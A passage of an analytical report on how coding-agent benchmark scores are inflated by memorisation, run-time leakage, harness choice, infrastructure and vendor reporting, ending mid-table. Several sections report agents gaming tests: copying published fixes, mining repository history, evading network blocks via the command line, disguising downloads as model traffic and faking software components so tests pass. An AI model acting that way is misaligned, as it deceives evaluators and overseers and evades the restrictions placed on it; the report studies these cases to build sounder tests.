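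Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much this familiarity adds to a score. They used software to disguise SWE-bench Verified tasks by paraphrasing the issue, renaming the project's files, classes and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the part near the bug, all without changing how the program behaved. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. Renaming lowered pass rates the most, while paraphrasing the issue made almost no difference. In one Django task, the tool took 37 steps on the original version and 217 on the disguised one to reach the same patch.

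To check whether the disguise had simply made the tasks harder, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model had lost about a quarter of its passes. A similar loss here would be a drop of about 4 points, which could easily go undetected in a sample this small. The largest drop, 14.4 points, came from a run on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation.

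Familiarity with a codebase is not always cheating. A developer who knows Django also finds the right file faster, and a team that builds on Django would want a tool with that knowledge. The 6.0 to 14.4 points therefore include some ability that would help such a team.

### Finding the fix during the test

Run-time leakage is easier to measure, because the tool's steps are on record. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit that Cursor published in June 2026. Reward hacking means earning the score without showing the ability the test measures. An auditing agent read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, run at "max" effort, on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing agent saw each task and every step the tool took, but not whether the patch passed.

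The auditor classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix, mainly in two ways. In 57% of all runs, the tool found the merged change or the repaired file on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's history, which can still contain later changes after benchmark builders restore the old version of the code.

One tool tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing program, using the copy installed on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear, and the tool concluded that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the solution. Another tool found a copy of SWE-bench on the web, including the hidden tests and reference solutions.

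Cursor then reran the benchmark in a sealed setup that replaced the repository's history with a single starting version and blocked the internet except for sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 dropped by less than a point.

The share of passes that came from retrieval also greatly overstates how much retrieval inflated the score. If 63% of Opus 4.8's passes came from retrieval, that is about 55 of its 87.1 points, yet sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently have solved about three quarters of the tasks whose answers it looked up.

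*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark. An unnamed leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The 114 lost tasks are 16% of the benchmark, close to Cursor's 14 points.

Training may teach models to look for the answers. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. During reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for each success, one model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. The model had learned to find fixes in the repository's history. After the team blocked this, the model found other ways to get the fixes.

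On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 also lost more points in the sealed setup at a higher effort setting: 3.8 at high and 9.1 at max. Jain also notes that the tool tried to find the answer more often when its instructions told it to keep working without stopping.

### Why leakage can reverse a ranking

If every tool gained equally from leakage, the scores would be too high but the order would survive. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual show that the gains are unequal. These are the six models in its table, each at the highest effort level listed:

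| Model | Open setup | Sealed setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer 2.5 drops from third place to last, and Opus 4.6 rises from last to third.

A simple formula shows how little retrieval this takes. Let s be the share of tasks that a tool can solve unaided, and f the chance that it finds a published answer to a task that it couldn't otherwise solve. Then:

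open score = s + (1 − s)f

For Composer 2.5, s is 71.6% and the open score is 79.2%, so f is about 27%. For Opus 4.6, f is about 1%. If Opus 4.6 had never looked anything up, Composer would have needed an f of only 16% to overtake it. The same f adds more to a weaker tool's score, because that tool has more unsolved tasks, so leakage narrows the gaps between tools even when they are equally good at finding answers.

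Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells an editor with its own model and the post recommends benchmarks built from non-public code, like the company's CursorBench. But Cursor's own model lost the most on SWE-Bench Pro, 20.7 points, and Jain writes that the company doesn't treat Composer's ordinary score there as reliable. The 63% figure depends on a model's judgment, but the sealed scores don't, and Scale AI found a loss of about the same size in a separate test.

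### Four remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Against contamination | Against run-time leakage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks newer than the model | Works until the next models train | None | Constant upkeep, few tasks at a time |
| Private tasks | Works if the code is private too | Works only if no copy of the fix is within reach | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
| Sealed environment | None | Strong | Less like real work |
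| Transcript review | Very little | Catches it afterwards | Reviewers make mistakes |

**Newer tasks.** *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming contest problems with their release dates, so a tester can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did much worse on problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on problems released after its official cutoff in November. Most other models showed no sharp change over the same months, so the later problems were probably not just harder. The drops occurred mainly on problems from one site, LeetCode, which shows that contamination can be limited to one part of a benchmark.

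SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, applies the idea to repository tasks. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) describe software that filtered about 450,000 pull requests down to 153,400 candidates and produced 21,336 working tasks. They chose 294 of these for the first benchmark. They run every model themselves in the same minimal harness, and Nebius promises in its *SWE-rebench* announcement to track contamination by model release date.

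In *SWE-rebench*, a conference talk, Badertdinov (2026) says that each month the team now gathers tasks from the previous month, checks them by hand and runs about 30 models on them, five times per task. One or two runs a month are invalid, and once a fault set the date on several test machines to the 1970s, which broke every test that depended on the time. Another project, SWE-bench-Live (2025), also planned monthly updates, but in March 2026 the latest entry in its news list was from June 2025.

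Fresh sets are also small. The March 2026 set, which Chen and colleagues used as a check, has 110 tasks, so the standard error of a score can be as high as 4.8 points. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 tasks across all months, but a fair comparison can use only tasks newer than the newest model being compared.

Using new tasks doesn't prevent run-time leakage, because a task enters the benchmark only after somebody has published the fix. Badertdinov describes how Claude Code found the fix for one of these new tasks in the repository's history. When the team removed the later history, Claude Code fetched the discussion from GitHub with its web tool. When they restricted that tool, it did the same from the command line.

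**Private tasks.** Unpublished tasks are less likely to end up in training data. But readers then have to trust the benchmark's maker about the tasks' quality, and outsiders can't run audits like OpenAI's, which exposed many faulty tests. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that the maker publish a representative sample of the tasks and keep the rest hidden.

The answers to private tasks can also leak at run time. Superconductor, which sells benchmarks built from a customer's own pull requests, ran one on its own code. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* reports that the tools found the original solution in 49 of 339 runs, mostly in the repository's history. In 12 of those 49 runs, the tool had looked for it on GitHub. After the company closed these routes, the top-ranked tool, Cursor with Grok 4.5, fell to eighth. The benchmark has only ten tasks, however,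 so its rankings would be fragile even without leaks.

Another option is to make a memorised fix less useful. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026), a benchmark of additions to one numerical software library, lets any patch that behaves properly pass, so there is no single answer to learn. Yan and Kjolstad warn that tasks and successful patches can still end up in later training data.

Testers seal off test environments to different degrees. In its runs of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes all repository history after the original issue. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes hiding the history and blocking five GitHub addresses, and cautions that stronger models may find ways around this. Blocking a list of sites leaves the rest of the web open, including any copies of the fix. Dan and colleagues instead block everything except the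 connection to the model.

Under their strict setup, some tools that could no longer download a software component built a fake one, which made the tests pass on the machine where the tool had worked. Gemini disguised a download request as traffic to its own model, but the block stopped that too. The researchers now copy each patch to a clean machine and run the tests there to catch the fakes. A fake inside the patch itself can still pass, so they also search patches for signs of forgery.

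Sealing can't remove what a model already knows. Opus 5 scored 99.4% in this setup, on tasks the team had also repaired, but all the fixes were public before the company trained the model. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't address memorisation, so the score could include remembered answers.

In a **transcript review**, someone, usually a model, reads what the tool did. CAISI, the AI testing centre within NIST, searched its own past transcripts and found models that had looked up answers to security challenges online. For its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside removed the leaked history from the test environments, then checked its runs with a judge model and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking. Public transcripts also let others check. When users discovered the history leak in SWE-bench, they could check the published runs to see whose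 scores it had affected.

A reviewer can see a tool download a fix, but a model that remembers the fix can write it without a visible lookup. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether a tool meant to cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes unearned passes from proven cheating. In one clear violation, a tool fetched the original version of the test file it was supposed to write. In another run, a tool put its tests in the wrong file and still passed, which showed that the grader was weak, but not that the tool had exploited it deliberately.

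### Rules that judge what the tool obtained

Benchmarks that allow internet access need rules about its use. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* sets different penalties for tools' and submitters' conduct. If a tool finds a solution online, that attempt scores zero. If the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the tool information about the tasks, the maintainers remove the whole submission. Each submission must include transcripts of all passing attempts. A judge model reads them, and submitters can challenge its verdicts.

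The maintainers list cases of both kinds. One company's tool contained encrypted solutions, and the company later apologised publicly. Another company's tool uploaded the test files during setup, which the company said was an accident. A third tool, ForgeCode, began by writing itself a file of instructions, which in several attempts included a solution from the internet. The maintainers changed the scores for those attempts to zero but didn't treat them as cheating by the company.

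Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* applies the same rule to its own runs of Terminal-Bench and spells it out for the judge: "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." Installing packages and reading documentation are fine. So is a search for the solution that finds nothing, provided that the tool then works out the answer itself. An attempt scores zero if the tool:

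- edits the tests or tampers with the grading
- copies the reference solution that comes with the task
- gets the solution or the expected output from any outside source, even if it then rewrites it
- gives a graded value that it never computed

For FrontierCode, whose tasks are private but come from public projects, Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's checks. A scanner searches each transcript for a fixed set of signs of leakage. An attempt that opened the original pull request automatically scores zero. If a passing attempt shows a weaker sign, such as fetching a file from a copy of the project, a judge model reviews it. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that passed but then lost their score because of these checks. It warns against comparing these shares between benchmarks, because the checks differ.

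Scoring attempts that involved retrieval as zero doesn't measure the same thing as sealing the environment. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro in the open setup and 73.0% in the sealed one. If Cursor had left the web open and given a zero to the 63% of passes that involved retrieval, the score would have been about 32%. The sealed score is a better estimate of what the model can do by itself, because the 32% also counts as failures the tasks that the tool could have solved but looked up instead. Testers need to state which rule they applied, since two honest testers could publish 73% and 32% for the same tool.

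The judge can also be wrong in either direction. Terminal-Bench's judge is Claude Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code, which competes on the same leaderboard, so the benchmark's appeals process is a useful safeguard.

### Developers use the web too

Developers search the web when they fix bugs, so a sealed test, which blocks web access, may seem unrealistic. If the maintainers of an open-source library have already fixed a bug, the best response is usually to find their fix and use it. A tool that does this well saves time, but a sealed test gives it no credit and also penalises tools that are good at reading documentation. Jain accepts that broad access can be a legitimate part of a test, so long as it doesn't change what the score means.

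The objection is weaker for public benchmarks, where every task has a published fix. Work on a company's own code rarely has one, because the features its developers need haven't been written yet. Suppose a tool solves 70% of tasks unaided and finds published answers to half of the rest. It would score 85% on a public benchmark but about 70% on private code, where its searches would usually find no answer.

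The most realistic test leaves the web open and uses tasks whose fix isn't on it. That requires private code, which outsiders can't inspect. Among public benchmarks, the rules of Terminal-Bench and Artificial Analysis come closest to this test, because they allow documentation but not the answer. If a vendor publishes both an open and a sealed score, a team that mainly maintains open-source software can reasonably give some weight to the open one, but a team that writes its own features should rely on the sealed one.

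## Separating the harness from the model, and counting cost

Even when a tool can't find the answers, its pass rate depends on both its model and its harness. To credit either one with a high score, a tester has to change it while keeping the other fixed. Three studies from 2026 ran the same models in different harnesses and found mostly small differences in pass rate, but sometimes large differences in cost.

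### What a harness does in one step

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, gives a definition that also fits coding. A harness is a set of three procedures. C builds the model's input from the current state, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. U carries out the action that the model chose, and T decides when to stop. Until T ends the attempt, the harness repeats:

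input = C(state)
action = the model's response to that input
(result, new state) = U(state, action)

In the SymPy task, for example, the harness sends the model its instructions, the bug report and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to search the code for "kern". The harness runs the search, adds the output to the history and sends everything again. An agent may need a hundred such steps for one task.

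Products differ in each procedure. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three that have little in common:

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step | 16,600 tokens | 7,000 tokens | 800 tokens |
| Tools | Command shell, file reading and editing | Command shell, file reading, editing and search, others | Command shell only |
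| When the history gets long | Condenses it | Drops old tool output, then condenses the rest | Trims each output, but ends the attempt when the history no longer fits |
| When a reply hits the length limit | Prompts the model to continue | Doesn't prompt it to continue | Never happened in the study |

Harnesses also set limits on steps, time or spending, and rules for retrying a failed action. A model may fit one set of tools better than another. *Reference Tables*, nilenso's analysis of 2,920 runs on SWE-Bench Pro with models from 2025, gives an example. In 291 of its 730 runs, GPT-5 tried to edit files with applypatch, a command its harness didn't have. nilenso attributes this to OpenAI having trained the model to use that command in Codex. Overall, 19.9% of GPT-5's steps failed, compared with 4.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness.

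### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, with no network access except to the model. To measure chance variation, they also reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed, which most earlier harness comparisons had not done.

All seven models attempted the 45 tasks that reviewers had expected to take a developer more than an hour. The table gives the pass rate of each pairing, averaged over its one to three runs:

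| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52% | 46% | 60% |
| HY4-Preview | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 49% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44% | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23% | 31% | 24% |

No harness led consistently. Each had the best average on two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The gap between two harnesses ranged from −14 to +9 points on individual models, but every gap was under 2 points when averaged over all seven. A single run could easily be misleading. In the first run of HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode, but in the second all three harnesses solved 24 tasks.

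At the median, two runs of the same model in the same harness had different outcomes on 13% of the 45 tasks, meaning that one run solved the task and the other didn't. The figure was also 13% for the same model in different harnesses, and 26% for different models in the same harness. Changing the harness therefore changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same setup.

With only 45 tasks, a comparison can't reliably detect even a large gap, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on the other tasks, of which 445 could be scored. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model, the 90% interval for the gap lay within 5 points of zero. The other four all involved OpenCode with a Qwen model. Even with this many tasks, a single run could be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points in the first run and 3.4 in the second. The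 second result alone would have counted as statistically significant, but over both runs the lead was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some pairings of model and harness did produce real differences. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode solved 70.1% of tasks, Claude Code 78.2% and mini-SWE-agent 79.3%. The likely cause is the limit on reply length. In 34 of OpenCode's attempts, the model's last reply reached the limit, and 33 of those attempts failed. Claude Code reached its own limit in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue and nearly always got further. When OpenCode's limit was raised, its successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports this explanation, though a difference of this size could still be chance (p = 0.076).

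OpenCode did best with a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, leading mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks in both runs. With the same model on the larger set, the gap was under 2 points. A harness's advantage on one model or set of tasks may therefore not hold on another.

Changing the tools within one harness made little difference. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the editing tools, then without the shell, then in a release one year older. It solved 34 to 37 of the 45 hard tasks each time, compared with 35 or 36 in the normal setup.

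### Three open-source harnesses and 300 attempts

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. Each model-harness pair attempted each task once, with a 15-minute limit, for 300 attempts in all.

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
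|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points within a model, and the 8-point gap has a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. The token counts differ by a factor of about 40.

The factor of 40 is probably too high. Goose's total for Qwen works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness in Liu and Han's study, sends 800 tokens of fixed text with every step, in addition to any history. Vats and Golev describe Goose as a heavyweight tool that loads a project's file tree at the start, so its reported total probably omits most of the text it resends. They acknowledge that differences in token accounting may explain part of the gap, and that Goose reports only one total. In *Harness-Bench*,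 Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran Goose and OpenCode on 300 workplace tasks, some of them in software engineering, and counted an average of 249,000 tokens per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode. OpenCode therefore used only 1.3 times as many tokens as Goose, though the tasks and models were different.

The harnesses also failed in different ways. Goose usually stopped without a solution, whereas OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong answer or ran out of turns. OpenCode more often ran out of time, partly because it had no limit on turns. Developers can deal more easily with a tool that stops without a solution than with one that presents a wrong answer as finished, but a pass rate counts both as failures.

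### Vendors' own harnesses against a neutral one

Vendors often tune a harness to their own models, which might give their products an advantage. Arjmandi (2026) tested this in *Harness or Model?* on 80 private tasks, 61 from company codebases and 19 from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK. Both models also ran in deepagents, an open-source harness that works with models from many vendors. Each combination attempted every task twice.

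| Model and harness | Solved | Median time, completed runs | Runs stopped at 20 minutes | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Claude Agent SDK | 48.8% | 392 seconds | 1 of 160 | $3.10 |
| Opus 4.8, deepagents | 50.0% | 596 seconds | 32 of 160 | $5.07 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex SDK | 55.6% | 280 seconds | 0 of 160 | $2.88 |
| GPT-5.5, deepagents | 54.4% | 420 seconds | 7 of 160 | $3.39 |

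The vendor's harness was 1.25 points behind with Opus 4.8 (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5) and 1.25 points ahead with GPT-5.5 (−4.4 to +6.9). The study therefore found no advantage but can't rule out a moderate one. The vendors' harnesses were clearly faster and appeared cheaper, although the cost figures for Opus 4.8 are less certain than they look.

The small average for Opus 4.8 may hide two larger, opposite effects. Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points on the codebase tasks and led by 23.7 on the contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these nearly cancel out. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. The 80 tasks were also not a random sample, because Arjmandi included all 24 tasks on which the two vendors' tools had disagreed in an earlier run.

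### Why earlier studies found gaps of 24 to 27 points

Liu and Han contrast their results with two earlier reports. Yao and colleagues reported a 23.8-point spread between six harnesses, and Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) reported a 27.4-point spread between five in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. Both teams have since extended their studies, and the newer results help explain the disagreement.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of individual SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used. Most earlier comparisons of harnesses relied on single runs, so chance could explain many of the smaller gaps, but not a 24-point gap.

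**Poor adapters.** An adapter is the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues tested the harness OpenClaw and the model GLM 5.1 with two adapters. With a bare adapter, which left the model to write out its changes as a patch, they solved 19.3% of the tasks, mainly because 69.1% of the patches had formatting errors and the grader couldn't apply them. With a full adapter, which let the model edit files and then extracted the changes itself, they solved 71.2%. A careless evaluator could easily mistake this 52-point difference for a difference between harnesses.

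Zheng and colleagues' current results come from three runs of each harness-model pair on 350 tasks, all with full adapters. They still show a gap of 24.3 points between the best and worst harnesses on one model, Qwen 3.6-flash. On the other two models, the largest gap is about 10 points. GenericAgent, a harness designed to use few tokens, scores lowest on all three models. Without it and a variant built from it, the gaps among the other five harnesses shrink to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points.

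A model can score poorly in a harness whose tools don't suit it. For nine of their ten models, Yao and colleagues now report gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst of seven harnesses. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap is 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose. In the Goose runs they inspected, Qwen repeatedly tried to call a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, whereas other models used the command shell. Training can also cause a mismatch. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

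Public leaderboard results are also hard to compare because whoever submits a result chooses its settings. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% in Codex CLI, but nobody controlled the other conditions. The same is true of the spread from 58.0% to 79.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, mentioned earlier. The top score in that spread came from ForgeCode, whose own instructions sometimes contained solutions from the internet.

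These results suggest that popular, well-maintained harnesses usually differ by a few points on the same model. Larger gaps tend to come from an unusual harness, a weaker model or a mismatch between the two. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, but those scores include partial credit. When they counted only fully completed tasks, even their best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied by 9 points. Evidence on the leading models is also limited. Liu and Han tested one, Claude Opus 5.5, and ran it only once in two of the three harnesses.

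### Memory, time limits and effort

The machine that runs the test can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of memory and processor time. At the strictest setting, the system killed any test environment that exceeded the benchmark's recommended amount, even briefly. With no limit, the loosest setting, the pass rate was 6 percentage points higher, and the share of attempts that ended in an infrastructure error fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

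Fewer crashes explain only part of the 6 points. Raising memory to about three times the recommended amount reduced crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the extra memory made new approaches possible. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models first install a large set of Python packages. Under tight limits, the installation runs out of memory before the model has written any code, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed. The memory setting can therefore favour one model over another.

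On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, Anthropic found that scores differed by only 1.54 points between the normal amount of memory and five times as much. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched the setups. Gorinova and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the company AI21, which also found that the resources given to each test environment affect the pass rate.

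Time limits matter most when one tool is slower. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed at that point. Of the 81 graded runs that reached the limit, 22 had already produced a passing patch. The original plan was to count every run that reached the limit as a failure. Under that rule, deepagents with Opus 4.8 would lose 11 of its 80 successes and fall from 50.0% to 43.1%, while Anthropic's harness, the Claude Agent SDK, would stay at 48.8% and lead by nearly 6 points. Counting timeouts as failures makes sense for a team that wants a tool to finish by itself, while grading the patch makes sense for one that only wants to know whether the tool can find the fix.

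A harness may choose the model's effort setting without telling the user. The year-old release of Claude Code in Liu and Han's study didn't turn on extended thinking, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, so it produced about a quarter of the usual output and cost 44% as much per attempt. It solved a similar number of tasks. The effect of thinking also depended on the harness. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, switching thinking off lowered mini-SWE-agent's pass rate by 11 points but raised Claude Code's and OpenCode's by 2 to 3 points, which could be chance. Setting every model to "high" doesn't guarantee equal conditions either, because vendors define their levels differently.

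### Cost per solved task

Tools with similar pass rates can differ widely in price. The price of an attempt is not enough for a comparison, because a cheap tool that usually fails may be an expensive way to get work done. The usual measure includes the failures:

cost per solved task = cost of all attempts / tasks solved

If every task gets one attempt, the cost per solved task equals the average cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate. Suppose tool A costs $1.00 an attempt and solves 50% of the tasks, while tool B costs $1.60 and solves 60%. Tool A costs $2.00 per solved task ($1.00 / 0.5), and tool B costs $2.67 ($1.60 / 0.6).

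A costs less per solved task, but it leaves more tasks unsolved. On 100 tasks, A solves 50 for $100 and B solves 60 for $160, so the ten extra solutions cost $6.00 each. That is worth paying if a developer would otherwise spend an hour on each. In Zheng and colleagues' results with GLM 5.1, GenericAgent solved 220 of the 350 tasks for $86, or 39 cents each, and Hermes Agent solved 256 for $389, or $1.52 each. The additional 36 tasks cost about $8.50 each.

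The formula also leaves out the developer's time. If reviewing an attempt costs r dollars, whether or not the attempt succeeds, the cost per solved task becomes (cost per attempt + r) / pass rate. In the invented example, A and B cost the same when r is $2, which pays for a minute or two of a developer's time. If r is $5, A costs $12.00 and B costs $11.00. A higher pass rate therefore matters more when people check every answer.

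In Liu and Han's study, how much the choice of harness affected cost depended on the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in solved tasks for the higher cost. The most expensive harness cost 14% more per solved task than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and 5% more with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set.

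Most of the cost comes from resending text. If a harness sends P tokens of fixed text with every step, and each step adds g tokens to the history, then n steps send roughly:

total input = nP + g × n(n − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a harness that sends little fixed text can still use more tokens if it takes more steps. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent averaged 141 steps and Claude Code 104, and their histories grew by about 1,040 and 1,310 tokens per step, respectively. The formula gives about 10 million input tokens for mini-SWE-agent and 9 million for Claude Code, even though Claude Code's fixed text is 20 times as long. In Liu and Han's measurements, the lightest harness also used the most tokens on this model.

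### Cached tokens, list prices and subscriptions

Token counts are a poor guide to cost because most of the input in a long run is text the model has already processed. Providers cache this text, meaning they store it and charge much less to read it again. Yao and colleagues list GPT-5.6 Sol's prices per million tokens as $4.00 for new input, $5.00 to store input and $0.40 to read stored input. A step that sends 100,000 tokens would cost $0.40 without caching. If 95,000 of those tokens are already cached and the provider stores the other 5,000 now, the step costs $0.038 + $0.025, or about 6 cents.

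The discount for reading stored input varies between vendors, with stored input costing 29% of the normal price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It applies only while the start of the input stays the same, so if a harness rewrites its history, the input may be charged at full price again. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with Qwen 3.6-flash, the harness nanobot read 65% of its input from storage and Hermes Agent read 97%. The 350 tasks cost $175 with nanobot and $104 with Hermes Agent, which solved more of them.

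Even careful researchers can get these calculations wrong, as Arjmandi did by counting stored tokens twice for deepagents. Anthropic's interface reports new input and stored input separately, but the library that deepagents uses reports one total that includes both. Arjmandi's software added the stored tokens to the input for both harnesses, so a deepagents run with 1,000 input tokens, of which 900 came from storage and 50 were being stored, was recorded as 1,950. The first version of the paper, from August, said that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task with Opus 4.8 and 1.8 times as much with GPT-5.5. Arjmandi withdrew those figures in September. The corrected costs are $5.07 against $3.10 with Opus 4.8, a ratio of 1.6, and $3.39 against $2.88 with GPT-5.5, a ratio of 1.2.

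Arjmandi then compared the estimates with what the providers had charged. For OpenAI, the two agreed to within 4%. Anthropic had charged $989, about $288 more than the recorded usage accounted for, and 58 runs had ended without a usage record. If all of the unexplained $288 came from the Claude Agent SDK, deepagents would be the cheaper harness with Opus 4.8. If it all came from deepagents, deepagents would cost more than twice as much. The study therefore doesn't settle which harness is cheaper with that model.

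All these figures use list prices, which many developers never pay. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* calculates costs from the price per token, including caching discounts, but notes that many people use coding tools through a subscription. On a flat fee, an extra attempt costs nothing until the developer reaches the plan's usage limit. If a developer solves 80 tasks a month on a $100 plan, each one costs $1.25, even if the tokens would have cost $3.00 at list price. The comparison between tools then depends on how many tasks each plan allows, which can't be worked out from list prices. A company that pays by the token should use the list price minus any negotiated discount.

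### When to hold the harness fixed

To compare models, a tester should run all of them in the same harness, with the same limits and on the same machines. But a single harness may favor some models over others. In Yao and colleagues' results, Qwen3.8-27B scored 6 points higher than Gemma-4-31B in OpenCode but 27 points lower in Goose. Testing in at least two harnesses shows whether the models' ranking depends on the harness.

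To choose a tool, a buyer should test each product as shipped, with its own instructions, tools and default settings. Forcing every product into the same setup would remove part of what the buyer is paying for. Artificial Analysis takes this approach in its index, which scores the product, model and settings together, averages three attempts at each task and lists each configuration of a product separately. The tasks, machines, time limits and network access should still be the same for every product. If product A wins such a test, it is the better tool for those tasks, but the test can't show whether its model is better.

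A team that has a preferred model and is considering a new harness should test both harnesses with that model and run the current one twice. If the new harness's lead is no larger than the difference between the two runs of the current one, the team has no evidence of a better pass rate and can decide on cost, speed and ease of use. The result applies only to that model. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode was the worst of the three harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B and the best with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so a team that changes models needs to repeat the test.

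## How vendors' choices shape the numbers

A vendor can test its tools properly and still mislead, because it also decides what to publish. It picks the benchmarks, the tasks that count, the number of attempts, the effort level, the rivals to compare against and the charts. Vendors often disclose these choices, but usually in a footnote or a table far down the page.

### Which benchmark

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), the April launch announcement, has a short table near the top and full tables at the end. An OpenAI model has the best score in all nine rows of the short table. In eight rows of the full tables, a model from Anthropic or Google beats every OpenAI model listed, and none of those rows is in the short table.

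One of the rows missing from the short table is SWE-Bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. For coding, the short table has Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 82.7% to 69.4%, and a private OpenAI benchmark with no scores for rival models. A reader could therefore cite the same page to show GPT-5.5 leading Opus 4.7 in coding by about 13 points or trailing it by about 6.

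The coding table in OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra, its "best model for software engineering", has six rows. The comparison here is with the highest-scoring model from another company in each row:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival listed | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
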